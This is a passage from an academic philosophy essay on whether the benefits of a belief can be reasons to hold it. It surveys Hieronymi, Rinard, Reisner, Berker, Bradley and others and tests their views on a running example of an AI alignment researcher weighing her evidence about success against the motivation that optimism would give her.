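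The definition includes anything a person takes to bear on the question, because people can reason badly. A later paper, *The Use of Reasons in Thought* (Hieronymi, 2013), gives the example of someone who expects a good day because she is a Capricorn. Her star sign is a bad reason for the belief, but it is a reason of the right kind, because she thinks it bears on how the day will go. The fact that she will feel better if she expects a good day is a reason of the wrong kind, though quite a good one, about as good as a person's reason for taking an aspirin for a headache.

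Supposing and imagining work differently from believing. If someone asks you to imagine that there is no heaven, the request and the ease of imagining it are both reasons to do so. A divine revelation would bear on whether there is a heaven, so it would be a reason to believe something, but it would not be a reason for or against imagining that there is no heaven. According to Hieronymi, a person who finds good reason to imagine something decides to imagine it and then, if all goes well, does so, much as she might decide to make dinner and then make it. She does not have to settle any further question about heaven first.

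This gives a reply to Kelly's puzzle. Anything good about an action bears on the question of whether to do it, so actions have no reasons of the wrong kind in this sense. A belief raises two questions, whether it is true and whether it would be good to have, and its benefits may answer only the second. The explanation doesn't depend on truth, because intentions also raise two questions. A government may be sure that an intention to retaliate would deter an attack, and also sure that it should not retaliate if the attack came. The value of deterrence makes the intention good to have, but doesn't bring the government any closer to intending to retaliate.

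Hieronymi rejects Shah's claim that anyone who asks whether to believe something must turn to the question of whether it is true. She replies that a person can instead ask whether the belief would be useful, but won't acquire the belief by answering that question. Shah had traced transparency to a disposition that comes with the concept of belief. Hieronymi prefers an explanation she admits is rather boring, that to believe something is to think it true, as any competent speaker knows. Her explanation also avoids Wald's objection that no norm could make it impossible to believe for the sake of a benefit, because it doesn't depend on a norm. Nobody can settle a question by appealing to something they themselves think has no bearing on it.

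### The researcher's two questions

The researcher who would work 50 hours a week instead of 35 has a convincing answer to the question of whether it would be good for her to believe that alignment will be achieved. It would be, because the belief would keep her working. If she accepts this, she believes that optimism would be good for her, and she may wish she were more optimistic. But she still hasn't answered whether alignment will be achieved, and she can go on thinking that it probably won't be.

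The account is about settling questions, and someone who puts the chance of success at 30% has not settled whether alignment will be achieved. We can extend it to her case easily enough by treating a credence as an answer to the question of how likely success is. The experiments on broken promises bear on that question. Her working week bears on it only if it affects the chance of success.

The conclusion of the argument from motivation is that the researcher has a reason to believe that alignment is achievable. Hieronymi sees some truth in the thought that extrinsic reasons are not "really" reasons for belief, but she considers it unhelpful to reserve the word for constitutive ones. She could therefore accept the conclusion, provided that "reason" means an extrinsic reason. In that sense, however, the conclusion means only that the belief would be good to have, which was already the premise.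 If the researcher announced at a meeting that she had a reason to believe that alignment is achievable, her colleagues would expect to hear about a result. They would feel misled if she then told them about her hours, even though she had said nothing false.

The propaganda case leaves open the possibility that the researcher's extra hours bear on both questions at once. She would spend them on alignment, so they might make success more likely, and they would bear on both questions to the extent that they did. The candidate's charm works differently, because she has her talent whether or not you believe in it, and the attractiveness of the belief is a sign of that talent. The researcher will work the extra hours only if she first becomes more optimistic. However much those hours could raise the chance of success, they would count as a constitutive reason because of that effect. If the same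 optimism also improved her sleep and her temper, those benefits would add to the case for having the belief, but not to the case for its truth unless they also helped the work.

### Are benefits only reasons to want the belief?

A simpler response to the argument from motivation is to deny that benefits are reasons for belief. On this view, they are reasons for something else, such as wanting the belief or trying to acquire it. Parfit and John Skorupski took this view, and Persson defends it at length in *Primary and Secondary Reasons* (2007).

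Persson argues against philosophers who think that a reason to want an attitude must also be a reason to have it. Suppose a demon threatens to hurt you badly unless you desire a saucer of mud. Everyone agrees that you have a reason to want to have this desire, and it sounds natural to say that you therefore have a reason to desire the mud. But suppose the demon requires you to have the desire on Friday of next week. You now have a reason to want to desire the mud next Friday. You have no reason to want any mud now, and Persson doubts that the supposed extra reason could be anything else.

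Persson treats Pascal's wager much as Shah did. The promised reward directly justifies wanting to believe in God, so it is strictly a reason for that desire and only in a loose, secondary sense a reason for believing. Persson adds that the belief would still be an indirect response in a creature that could produce beliefs in itself at will, because the creature would first want the belief and the want would then produce it.

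Hieronymi agrees that the benefits of a belief are reasons for second-order attitudes towards it, such as wanting to have it. But she objects that this solution assumes what needs explaining. If a reason is whatever counts in favour of an attitude, then the benefits of believing p count in favour of believing p, even if they also count in favour of wanting to believe it. The benefits of imagining something, for example, are reasons to imagine it and not merely reasons to want to. Anyone who says that belief is different has to explain how. Hieronymi's answer is that believing p amounts to settling the question of whether p, and the benefits of believing p leave that question unsettled.

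Persson does explain his distinction, in terms of the response that a piece of reasoning directly justifies, and he says it seems to be the same as Hieronymi's. Parfit's original labels came with no such explanation. Once one is added, the simpler view and Hieronymi's differ about the researcher's case only over whether to call the fifteen hours a "reason". On both views, the hours give her grounds for wanting to be more optimistic and perhaps for trying to become so.

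### Schroeder, Sharadin and the ducks

Mark Schroeder (2012), in *The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons*, argues against the idea that reasons of the right kind for a belief are all evidence for or against what is believed, and that those for an intention are all reasons for or against the action. He says this leaves out a third option, since a person wondering about p can believe it, believe that it is false, or do neither. If the evidence for p is only slightly stronger than the evidence against it, believing p is usually irrational. He concludes that something must count against believing p without being evidence that p is false.

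Schroeder's example against Hieronymi concerns an intention. You have to decide whether to drive to Los Angeles tomorrow. Your brother will call later to say whether he will be there, so it makes sense to wait. But your spouse needs a decision now to plan around the car. That need is a reason to form an intention, though it doesn't matter to your spouse which one. It has what Schroeder calls the earmarks of the right kind of reason. For instance, you can easily form an intention in response to it, and it seems to make doing so rational in a way that a cash prize for deciding early would not. Yet it doesn't bear on whether to drive.

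Hieronymi replies that deciding whether to drive is separate from deciding to make up your mind about it, and that your spouse's need is an excellent reason for the second decision. Someone can make the second without the first, for example by resolving to make up her mind by bedtime and then failing to. Hieronymi adds that your spouse's request also changes the first decision. Before the request, you couldn't settle on a plan because you expected your brother's call to give you reason to change your mind. Once your spouse is relying on what you decide, you will have a new reason to stick to it, so the information you already have becomes enough to decide.

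Hieronymi thinks that Schroeder gives the earmarks too much authority. He treats whatever has the earmarks of a right-kind reason as a right-kind reason, but something can have the earmarks without being one. Earmarks help us find examples at the start of an inquiry, and a good theory may later show that some of those examples were not right-kind reasons.

Schroeder answers that a theory of fish is right to leave out whales, but one that left out tuna would be a bad theory, even if it explained why tuna don't count. He gives up one of his own examples, in which you put off choosing a graduate school because the smoke alarm is ringing, and agrees that the alarm is only a reason not to deliberate just then. He keeps the example of the car. If you had already decided whether to drive, your spouse's need to plan would not be a reason to deliberate further, but it would be a reason to keep the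 intention you had. He concludes that this need supports having an intention and not just the activity of forming one.

That is a fair objection to the reply about two decisions, at least for someone who has already made up their mind. Schroeder also complains that Hieronymi hasn't explained how a consideration could bear on whether to do something except by supporting either doing it or not doing it. Her remarks about when the information at hand is enough suggest a possible answer, but she doesn't develop them into a general account of reasons for staying undecided.

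The argument from motivation gains little if Schroeder is right. Your spouse's need favours having some intention but doesn't favour driving over staying at home, whereas the researcher's hours favour a particular answer about alignment. Schroeder counts a reward like Pascal's as a reason of the wrong kind. He does think the stakes can affect whether a belief is rational, but being wrongly convinced that alignment will be achieved could be disastrous, so in the researcher's case the stakes seem to count against settling on optimism.

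Sharadin raises a different objection, that some attitudes have reasons of both kinds even though settling a question never amounts to having those attitudes. Admiring Lara for her generosity is an example. Someone could settle any number of questions about her generosity and courage and form only judgments about her, but admiring her also involves feeling something. Fear is an even clearer case, since a person can be quite certain that something is dangerous without being afraid of it. Leaving out such attitudes would be awkward for a general theory. Gertken and Kiesewetter recount in *The right and the wrong kind of reasons* that the distinction between the two kinds of reasons first arose in debates about whether being valuable consists in there being reasons for favourable attitudes, such as admiration.

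Hieronymi anticipated this kind of doubt. We can ask someone why she admires Lara and expect to hear her reasons, not an account of how the admiration began. If it were enough to reply that admiring Lara is useful, admiration would be like imagining, and being paid for it would not seem odd. Since it does seem odd, Hieronymi infers that admiration probably involves settling some set of questions, though she grants that they will be hard to identify. She has tried to identify them for resentment, where they include whether the wrong was genuine and whether it still matters. Sharadin would presumably say that a person could answer all of those questions and feel no resentment.

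Hieronymi's 2013 reply to Schroeder contains a more cautious defence that also works against Sharadin. There she claims only to have explained the distinction for attitudes that people form by settling questions. She compares this with research on autism, which doctors identify by a group of symptoms. An account of the mechanism behind some cases would not be mistaken just because it failed to cover the rest, which might have a different cause. Her account does cover belief, and Sharadin himself finds it plausible that answering the question of whether the concert begins at eight is forming a belief about when it begins. If his objection succeeds, her theory is less general than she hoped, but its implications for the researcher are the same.

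### Logins: two ways to ask "Why believe it?"

Hieronymi separates two questions about a belief. Logins (2022), in *An Application of the Erotetic View* ("erotetic" means "to do with questions"), finds an ambiguity in a single question, "Why believe p?" Someone who asks it may want an argument, and a good answer then gives premises from which one could reason to p. Or they may want an explanation of why a person ought to believe p. Logins holds that an appropriate answer to either request is a reason to believe p, and that neither kind of reason reduces to the other. Logins uses this ambiguity to argue that evidentialists and pragmatists are each right about something.

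An example that doesn't involve benefits shows how the two can differ. A building is on fire and a woman inside doesn't know it. The fact that it is on fire without her knowing seems to be a reason for her to check that she is safe, and it helps to explain why she ought to. But she could never use this fact as a premise, because if she knew there was a fire, it would no longer be true that she didn't know.

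Logins thinks the benefits of a belief can be reasons for it without being premises in good reasoning towards it. Good reasoning has to correspond to a good argument, and the comfort of believing in God is no argument for God's existence. If incentives could be arguments, he says, a philosopher who offered a bribe for believing that pragmatism is false would have produced a good argument against pragmatism. So on his view, evidentialists are right that benefits can't be premises in good reasoning towards a belief. But if someone ought to believe p because terrible things will happen otherwise, the terrible things are part of the explanation of why she ought to, so pragmatists are right that they can be reasons to believe p.

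Logins thinks the two sorts of reason never compete, because they belong to different situations. While the researcher is still working out what to believe about alignment, she doesn't know that she ought to believe it will be achieved, so she has nothing to explain yet, and only evidence can help her. Someone else who already knew that she ought to believe it could cite her fifteen hours to explain why. Logins admits that he has no decisive argument against evidentialists who deny that such an explanation counts as a reason. But he claims that his view is simpler, because it doesn't have to treat anyone's intuitions as mistaken. Evidentialists who redescribe the benefits as reasons for wanting the belief have to explain why the benefits seem to so many people to favour the belief itself.

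Hieronymi could accept most of this, since the benefits of a belief do bear on whether it would be good to have. But on Logins's view, fifteen hours a week of useful work can explain why the researcher ought to be optimistic only if it's true that she ought to be. Logins allows that if there is no sense in which a person ought to believe something, there are no explanatory reasons to believe it either. To use this view in support of the argument from motivation, pragmatists need a separate argument that benefits can make it true that a person ought to believe something, and several of them have offered one.

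## The pragmatist case, and how benefits would be weighed against evidence

Pragmatists think that someone sometimes ought to hold a belief partly because of its benefits, and they usually begin with examples. Rinard (2015), in *Against the New Evidentialists*, describes a patient whose chance of surviving an illness is about 20% if she believes that she will survive and about 5% if she doesn't. That difference seems to be a good reason for her to believe that she will survive, even though it is not in itself evidence that she will, and she will probably die whatever she believes. Similarly, an athlete who performs better when she expects to do exceptionally well seems to have a reason to expect it.

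Shah would say that the patient has a reason to acquire the belief, not a reason to believe. Rinard thinks his argument proves too much, since it would also rule out ordinary reasons for wearing wool socks, but she doubts that either side has an argument that would convert the other. She intends her examples to show only that pragmatism is a natural starting point.

### Judging beliefs as we judge everything else

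In *Equal treatment for belief*, Rinard (2018) proposes that the same general principles govern how we answer "What should I believe?" and "What should I do?" For example, if people should do whatever has the highest expected value (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), they should also hold whichever available belief has the highest expected value. If they should instead do whatever best serves their ends, they should also believe whatever best serves their ends. Requiring people to act for the best but believe according to the evidence would go against the spirit of the proposal, because it would treat belief as a special case.

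A belief is open to someone, in Rinard's sense, if she has direct or indirect control over whether she holds it. Most people can live in the country if they choose, though not immediately. Similarly, someone may be able to acquire a belief by choosing which evidence to attend to or whom to spend time with. Many beliefs are not open to us. For example, a person who sees a chair in front of her can't help believing that it is there. Rinard doesn't think this sets belief apart, because people also sneeze and fall asleep without choosing to. Our control over belief can also fail, but she thinks the same is true of action. Someone about to fill in a form may suddenly become paralysed, and a neuroscientist could in principle disable a person's brain just before she formed an intention.

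Suppose the researcher could become more confident by spending a year among optimists. If expected value is the right standard, she should do so and hold the more confident belief when

value of the extra fifteen hours a week > expected cost of the mistakes that a less accurate estimate would cause.

The harm could be very large, because her estimate affects which projects she chooses, whether she supports slowing AI development, and how far she trusts a good result on a test of deception. So Rinard's proposal gives her a reason to be optimistic but doesn't settle whether she should be.

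Unlike most pragmatists, Rinard denies that evidence is a reason for belief in its own right. Her view, which she calls robust pragmatism, is that every benefit of a belief is a reason to hold it, and nothing else is. For example, if believing I could jump over a stream would make my life go better, that is a reason for me to believe it. She argues that anyone who accepts that the patient has a reason to believe she will survive has no principled way to exclude benefits in other cases. She rejects as ad hoc the view, which some readers find in William James, that benefits count only when the evidence leaves a question open.

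Rinard thinks evidence is nearly always a reason for belief because true beliefs are useful or satisfy our curiosity. Suppose a reliable friend who is collecting you from the airport says that he will be driving a white Toyota Camry. On Rinard's view, you have a reason to believe him because you need to find the car. If an ornithologist tells you that there are black swans in Australia, which you will never visit, believing it has no such use. But if you are curious about birds, you want to have true beliefs about them, and that is enough to give you a reason. Rinard therefore sees no need to add that evidence is a reason just because it is evidence. She accepts that evidence would give you no reason to believe anything about a matter if you had no curiosity about it and a true belief about it would not help anyone even slightly.

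This is hard to accept. Suppose an accountant who has no interest in AI, and whose opinions about it will never affect anyone, hears about the experiment on broken promises. On Rinard's view, he has no reason to become less optimistic about alignment. Many people would say he does have a reason, and that it just doesn't matter much whether he responds to it. For the researcher, however, a great deal may depend on the accuracy of her beliefs about alignment, so robust pragmatism makes evidence a strong reason. It is far from obvious that fifteen hours a week would outweigh it.

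### Pluralists

In *Banks, Bosses, and Bears*, Leary (2021) contrasts robust pragmatists with pluralists, who hold that evidence and benefits both have genuine authority over what we should believe. Leary, Andrew Reisner and Miriam McCormick all defend pluralist views. The idea extends to other attitudes. If admiring your boss would get you promoted, a pluralist can count that as a reason to admire her, alongside her intelligence.

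Reisner (2018), in *Pragmatic Reasons for Belief*, defends benefits as reasons for belief with a more elaborate example than Rinard's. A demon will do something terrible unless you believe a claim that your evidence counts against. Evidentialists usually say that this is a reason to want the belief or to cause yourself to have it. So Reisner adds three details: the demon will act anyway if you cause yourself to have the belief, you happen to have it already, and you don't want to have it. You have saved everyone, but you have gone against your evidence, done nothing to bring the belief about, and lacked the desire that evidentialists say you have reason to have. On their view, you have not conformed to any of your reasons, a verdict Reisner finds rather high-minded.

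Evidentialists can agree that it is wonderful that you have this belief. As Shah pointed out, something can be wonderful without anyone having a reason for it. Reisner's example works only if we also judge that you are believing as you ought to, and someone could think you are extraordinarily lucky to have the belief without making that judgment.

McCormick's argument, as Reisner summarises it, is about what it is to be an agent. As people pursue their aims, they shape their minds as well as their surroundings, sometimes directly and sometimes indirectly, as Pascal advised. McCormick sees no principled reason why asking whether a claim is true should set the standards for belief while indirect methods have no bearing on them. True beliefs usually help people achieve their aims, but sometimes a false one would give them more confidence or a happier life.

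Other arguments start from ethics. Berislav Marušić argues that nobody can sincerely promise to do something without believing she will do it. Reisner adapts one of his examples to two social statisticians who are getting married. They know the divorce rate and that they are probably not exceptions to it. If they have good reason to promise to stay together for life, they seem to have a reason to believe they will, despite the statistics. The researcher could find herself in the same position if a colleague asked her to promise five more years on a project that most people leave after two. Her promise might give her a reason to believe she will keep working, but not that alignment will be achieved, since she can't sensibly promise that.

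A pluralist would say that the evidence is a reason for the researcher to stay at 30%, and that the extra hours are a reason to be more optimistic. Reisner thinks these reasons together determine what she ought to believe. Richard Feldman, whose view Leary also describes, disagrees. On his view, she might have most epistemic reason (reason connected with truth) to stay at 30% and most practical reason to be confident, but there would be no further fact about what she ought to believe overall.

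All these pragmatists can accept the conclusion of the argument from motivation, which is only that the researcher has *a* reason to believe that alignment is achievable. Leary observes that even a robust pragmatist can agree with evidentialists that only evidence makes a belief epistemically justified or turns it into knowledge. If the researcher moved her estimate to 60% because the belief would motivate her at work, a pragmatist could approve of the belief and still deny that it was epistemically justified. A government that asked for her estimate would presumably want an epistemically justified one.

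### The books in Berker's office

Someone can have a reason to believe something without having enough reason, so a pluralist needs to know how benefits weigh against evidence. Berker (2018), in *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief*, argues that there is no sensible way to weigh them, and that this is a reason to think benefits are not reasons for belief at all.

Berker begins with a familiar difference between acting and believing. If you have equally strong reasons to do two incompatible things, and no other reasons, you may do either. But if your evidence for and against a claim is equally strong, you may not pick a side and should instead suspend judgment, which for Berker means taking a neutral attitude to the claim, not merely having no opinion about it.

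Berker's main example is the claim that there is an odd number of books in his office. If two equally reliable friends have counted them, and one tells you the number is odd while the other tells you it is even, you should suspend judgment. In a second case, nobody has counted, but Berker offers you $1,000 to believe the number is odd and $1,000 to believe it is even. If these offers are reasons for belief, it would be very strange for them to require you to suspend judgment, since you would then get nothing. Instead, it seems you may believe either claim but may not stay neutral.

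The obvious way to combine evidence and benefits would be to add up the total reason for each attitude and compare the totals. Let each friend's report and each offer have a strength of 10:

| | Believe it is odd | Believe it is even | Suspend judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two conflicting counts | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Two equal offers | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The totals are the same, so any rule based only on totals must give the same answer in both cases. But only the conflicting counts, not the offers, require you to suspend judgment. The difference depends on where the reasons came from, and adding them up loses that information.

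A more popular idea is that benefits matter only when the evidence is tied. There is a similar view about morality and self-interest. If you have promised to be home for dinner, and could keep your promise by walking along the river or through the city, morality leaves the choice open and you may take the route you prefer. Berker argues that the comparison is misleading because morality allows either route, while tied evidence allows neither belief and requires you to suspend judgment. So a benefit that makes belief the right attitude overrides that requirement rather than breaking a tie between acceptable options.

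The tie-breaking view is also wrong about cases in which you would be paid to suspend judgment. Suppose that your friends' counts conflict, and that Berker will pay you $1,000 to suspend judgment or a larger sum to believe that the number is odd. If the difference is one cent, you should surely suspend judgment. If it is a million dollars, a pragmatist ought to say that you should believe. But on the tie-breaking view, the evidence no longer matters once it is tied, so even a one-cent difference would require belief.

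The answer must change at some amount between a cent and a million dollars, and Berker argues that this amount depends on the evidence. If nobody has counted the books, a cent may well be enough. If two careful friends have counted them and disagree, it should take more. So a satisfactory rule has to consider how strong the evidence on each side is, as well as whether it is tied.

Berker avoids the problem by arguing that what people call practical reasons for belief are really reasons to act, by getting yourself to hold the belief. The two offers of $1,000 are like offers to pay you for swallowing either of two pills, and you may swallow whichever you like. The conflicting counts are reasons for belief, so they require you to suspend judgment. Nobody needs a rule for combining the counts with the offers, because they are reasons for different things.

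This explanation also counts against Persson's suggestion that benefits are reasons to want a belief. Suppose two equally good friends of yours are competing in an election. You should want each of them to win, though only one can, and you would be a poor friend if you picked one and were indifferent to the other. By the same reasoning, Berker's offers should make you want to have each of the two beliefs, even though they leave you free to choose which one to bring about.

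Berker still has to explain why belief and action differ. He suggests that belief, unlike action, has a neutral alternative, but he doesn't rely on this. He argues against pragmatists that their account needs a rule for weighing benefits against evidence, and that every rule he can find is either implausible or too contrived. This argument depends on how well he has surveyed the possible rules.

### Rules for combining evidence and benefits

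Reisner had proposed in 2008 that if the benefits or costs of an attitude are above some very high threshold, they alone determine what a person ought to believe, and otherwise the evidence alone does. For ordinary benefits, this rule gives the same results as evidentialism. A few hours' extra work would probably not affect what the researcher ought to believe, but a threat to many lives might.

Berker's objection concerns cases where the stakes rule out one attitude but leave two others. To adapt his example, suppose that something disastrous will happen if the researcher believes that alignment will be achieved. She could still disbelieve it or suspend judgment. If her evidence is strongly against success, she should disbelieve it, and if her evidence is evenly balanced, she should suspend judgment. On Reisner's rule, however, the evidence no longer counts, so the two attitudes would be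 equally good in either case. It is hard to see how a penalty for belief could make disbelief acceptable on balanced evidence when it wasn't before.

Reisner also describes a version in which we weigh the evidence first, then add one very strong reason for the attitude it favours when we weigh the benefits. That gives the right answers so far. But Berker considers what happens as the evidence of success improves. At first the researcher should disbelieve that alignment will be achieved. When the evidence becomes balanced, she should suspend judgment, and disbelief is no longer acceptable. When the evidence strongly favours success, it supports only the belief that would cause the disaster. No reason now supports either of the other two attitudes, so disbelief becomes acceptable again. Learning that alignment will probably be achieved would therefore make it acceptable for the researcher to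 believe that it won't be.

Chris Howard's 2020 proposal deals with this problem. He keeps the threshold, but above it he gives benefits priority instead of letting them silence the evidence. We first ask which attitudes the benefits allow, then choose the one that the evidence supports best. When the evidence strongly favours success, suspending judgment fits it better than disbelief, so the researcher should suspend judgment. But one cent may still decide the matter if $10 million for suspending judgment and $10 million and one cent for believing are both above the threshold, and the benefits allow only the more profitable attitude.

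Bradley (2023), in *Can we combine practical and epistemic reason?*, raises two further objections to Howard's rule. First, it leaves out how far a benefit would move someone from what the evidence supports, though a smaller benefit should be enough to make a believer of an agnostic than of an atheist. Second, it leaves out how much evidence the person has. In Bradley's example, Lazy Les and Earnest Eric both think there is a 20% chance that God exists, Les because the idea strikes him as implausible and Eric after years of study. A threat that ought to move Les might not be enough to move Eric.

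Bradley suggests that the evidence fixes a rational credence and that benefits can push it, at a cost:

cost of moving = distance from the credence the evidence supports × weight of the evidence.

In his example, the evidence supports a credence of 0.2 that God exists, and its weight is 30. God will inflict a loss of 2 units on anyone whose credence is below 0.3. Moving to 0.3 would lose 0.1 × 30 = 3 units, so it is better to stay at 0.2 and accept the punishment. If God required a credence of 0.6, the loss from moving there would be 12 units.

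Suppose the researcher would need a credence of 0.6 to work the longer week, and her evidence has the same weight as in Bradley's example. The penalty for moving from 0.3 to 0.6 would be 0.3 × 30 = 9 units, so the extra hours would have to be worth more than that. If she read widely enough to double the weight of her evidence and still arrived at 0.3, the penalty would rise to 18. On this account, the people who know most about alignment need the largest benefits to justify unsupported optimism.

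The rule also handles Berker's examples well. Suppose that believing the number of books is odd requires a credence of 0.9. With tied evidence, the starting point is 0.5, so the penalty for moving to 0.9 is 0.4 × the weight of the evidence. If nobody has counted, the weight is close to zero and an offer of a cent may be enough. If two careful friends have counted, it takes more. Equal offers for "odd" and "even" make both beliefs acceptable if the offers are worth more than the penalty. Otherwise you should stay neutral. The rule also avoids the strange result about disaster. If the disaster is bad enough, the researcher's credence should rise with the evidence of success but stop just below the level that would trigger the disaster. Berker doubted that any rule could handle such cases without becoming too complicated, but this one is quite simple.

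The rule needs numbers that nobody knows how to supply. Bradley allows that we might replace multiplication with some other function, and that we should probably multiply the cost again by how much evidence matters compared with everything else. Someone who thinks that only evidence is a reason for belief could make that multiplier infinite, and someone who thinks that evidence is never a reason in itself could make it zero. So the rule shows that pluralism is coherent, but gives no reason to prefer it to evidentialism or robust pragmatism. Bradley acknowledges this, since he assumes from the start that both kinds of reason exist.

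Reisner also objects that weighing makes belief too sensitive to small changes. If the extra hours were worth slightly more than 9 units, the researcher ought to have a credence of 0.6. If her project then became slightly less valuable, she ought to drop back to 0.3, though she had learned nothing about whether alignment would be achieved. Bradley replies that close decisions are always like this. A slight improvement in a charity can change whether someone ought to give a dollar away or save it. If the result still seems odd in the case of belief, he suggests, that is because it is odd to weigh benefits against evidence at all. An evidentialist would agree and take this as a good reason not to weigh them.

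### Is balanced evidence a reason to suspend judgment?

Mark Schroeder's work suggests another reply, which denies that evidence and benefits combine in different ways. He holds that when the evidence for and against a claim is equally strong, this balance is a further reason to suspend judgment. In the table above, the conflicting counts would then add to the last column. If they add more than 10, suspending judgment wins by ordinary addition. In the case of the two offers, there is no such extra reason, so you may believe either claim. A pluralist could then add up all the reasons.

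Berker admires the simplicity of this reply but doubts that the extra reason behaves as it requires. The extra reason has to be stronger than the reasons on either side, however strong those are, and he sees no independent explanation of why it should be. He also suspects double counting, because the extra reason exists only because of the reasons it has to outweigh. The case of the disaster also causes the same trouble as before. When the evidence strongly favours success, the extra reason to suspend judgment disappears, because the evidence is no longer balanced. That leaves only the danger of believing in success and the weaker evidence for failure, so on this view the researcher ought to believe that alignment will fail.

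Schroeder's view may answer the complaint about strength. If Schroeder is right that something other than contrary evidence can count against belief, the risk of being wrong might explain why suspending judgment is better whenever the evidence is nearly balanced. That would not answer the complaint in the case of the disaster, where the evidence clearly favors one side.

### Pragmatists who don't combine the two

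A robust pragmatist has only one kind of reason to weigh, so she needs no rule for combining two kinds. But she must explain why tied evidence seems to require us to suspend judgment. The natural explanation is that attitudes that fit the evidence are generally useful to have. When your friends' counts conflict, you have a practical reason to suspend judgment, and you can weigh that reason against any money you are offered.

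Berker replies that this is the same as Reisner's two-stage weighing, in which we first find out which attitude the evidence favours and then give that attitude a practical reason. So if her evidence that alignment will be achieved improved, the researcher threatened with disaster could again become free to deny it. This seems to me a poor objection to robust pragmatism, because a robust pragmatist need not accept such a crude account of why evidence is useful. If accurate estimates are useful, then a slightly inaccurate estimate is usually more useful than a very inaccurate one. The pragmatist can therefore say that when belief is too dangerous, the researcher should stay as close to the evidence as is safe.

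Feldman doesn't need a combining rule either, because he thinks nothing follows from evidence and benefits taken together. Berker asks him why reasons connected with truth should require neutrality when they are tied. Their connection with truth can't be the explanation. Suppose you want to learn the rules for impeaching a president, and two libraries would be equally good. Your reasons for going to each are connected with truth, but you may go to either. Tied reasons for belief seem to require neutrality, while tied reasons for action seem to leave us free to choose. We should expect this if offers of money are reasons for action.

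Maguire and Woods (2020), in *The Game of Belief*, offer an alternative that keeps a distinct standard for belief but gives it less authority. They compare it to the standards of a game. In chess, whether a move is correct doesn't depend on whether anyone benefits from it. But as Leary explains their view, the standards of chess affect what you really ought to do only if you have some further reason to play and try to win. If you are playing a small child who is close to tears, the best move on the board may not be the one you ought to make. Similarly, evidence determines which beliefs are correct by the standards of belief, but whether you ought to meet those standards is a practical question.

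On this view, a credence of 0.3 is the right move for the researcher if her evidence supports it. The fifteen hours can't make 0.6 a better move, but can only give her a reason not to play well. The view preserves the feeling that her hours are irrelevant to how likely success is, and it avoids Berker's demand for a way to weigh evidence and benefits on the same scale.

Evidentialists will reject the comparison with chess because someone who declines to play has no reason to follow its standards, whereas the researcher can't plan her work without some view of her prospects. They think that when the evidence shows a safety method fails, she ought to believe that it fails, whether or not she has a further reason to care about being right. Maguire and Woods can reply that she nearly always has such a reason. The dispute is then about the rare cases where she doesn't, and about the patient whose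 belief might save her own life.

### When benefits call for a compromise

The replies so far accept that we are free to choose when practical reasons are tied. Baras (2021) denies this in *Epistemic vs Practical Balancing of Reasons*. If you have ten free hours a week, and equally good reasons to spend them with your family and to spend them preparing lectures, often you should divide the time rather than pick one and neglect the other.

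Baras distinguishes reasons to do an exact amount of something from reasons to do more or less of it. If one eccentric billionaire offers you $1,000 to spend exactly three hours with your family, and another offers $1,000 for exactly seven, a compromise of five hours would earn you neither payment. The value of family life is a reason to spend more time at home, and the value of your lectures is a reason to spend less. When reasons of this second kind conflict, they often call for a compromise.

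He thinks evidence always works in this second way, as a reason to raise or lower a credence. If two equally reliable forecasters put the chance of rain at 40% and 60%, you should settle on 50%. Some benefits may work like this too. Suppose one friend accuses another of assault, and friendship gives us practical reasons to believe our friends. You have such a reason on each side, and choosing one story arbitrarily would make no sense. Berker's offers of $1,000 leave you free to choose because each is for a particular belief, not because they are practical reasons.

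If Baras is right, Berker has drawn the line in the wrong place, but Baras's examples don't fully establish this. As he recognises, a critic can say that dividing your time is best only when it does the most good overall, in which case you simply have most reason to divide it. If each hour had the same value wherever you spent it, every division would be equally good. Baras answers that one could say the same about evidence, but we would still have to look at the particular benefits to find out whether a compromise is best.

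### Hope and urgency

Berker's puzzle can be applied to alignment. Suppose new results leave the evidence for and against success equally strong, so the researcher's credence in success rises to 0.5. She works 35 hours a week while she is undecided. She would work 50 if she believed alignment would be achieved, because she would feel hopeful, or if she believed it would not be, because she would feel there was no time to lose. On the evidence, she should suspend judgment. If the benefits are reasons for belief, they favour both conclusions equally, and either one over suspending judgment.

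Baras's compromise does not help her. Spending moderate amounts of time on both family and lectures can be worthwhile, but she works least in the middle position, so she would do better to move towards either extreme.

Bradley's rule lets her move from 0.5 in either direction if fifteen hours a week are worth more than what she loses by leaving it. Under Howard's rule, the answer depends on whether the hours reach his threshold. If they do, the benefits rule out indecision, but the evidence doesn't favor either hope or despair. A robust pragmatist would look for other differences between the two beliefs, and would probably find some. A mistaken optimist might trust a dangerous system, while a mistaken pessimist might abandon a method that would have worked. These consequences of being wrong could easily outweigh the hours.

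According to Berker, she has a reason to bring about one belief or the other, and may choose which. She could join an office of optimists or read alarming books. Neither plan gives her a reason to think that alignment will or won't be achieved.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use the argument from motivation to support optimism. Even if benefits are reasons for belief, the argument supports whichever belief keeps a person working, whether or not that belief is optimistic.

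Some people do not have to choose between hope and urgency, because the two can concern different claims. Someone whose credence in success is 0.5 may be encouraged that alignment is probably achievable and alarmed that people may well fail to achieve it, and both responses would fit her evidence. The researcher cannot separate them this way, because her longer week depends on what she believes about success itself.

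## Must a reason be able to lead directly to belief?

On Shah's and Kelly's views, the motivation a belief provides isn't a reason to hold it, so there is no need to weigh fifteen hours a week against the evidence. Shah holds that a reason for a belief must be able to move a person towards it in deliberation, and Kelly holds that she must be able to base the belief on that reason. Pragmatists have a good reply, that many ordinary practical reasons couldn't pass these tests either.

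### Wool socks

Rinard imagines that you are about to go snowshoeing and have to choose your socks. Wool is warmer than cotton, which is surely a reason to wear wool socks. But thinking about their warmth leads directly only to an intention to take certain steps, such as opening a drawer and finding the socks, and not to wearing them. If a reason had to lead directly to the thing it is a reason for, as Rinard takes Shah to require, the warmth of the socks would not be a reason to wear them.

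Kelly's test gives an equally odd result. After a while on the snow, your feet get too hot and your wool socks are no longer comfortable, but you keep wearing them until you have sat down and taken off your snowshoes. Because you are still wearing the socks after the reason has gone, the test implies that comfort was never your basis for wearing them. Rinard finds the same pattern in moving to the country for cleaner air and in sitting in the front row to pay attention to a talk.

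The researcher's fifteen hours seem to work the same way. Much as the warmth of wool leads you to the drawer, the hours could lead her to spend a year among optimists, which might raise her confidence. Rinard argues that if an indirect route doesn't stop the warmth from being a reason, it can't stop the hours from being one either.

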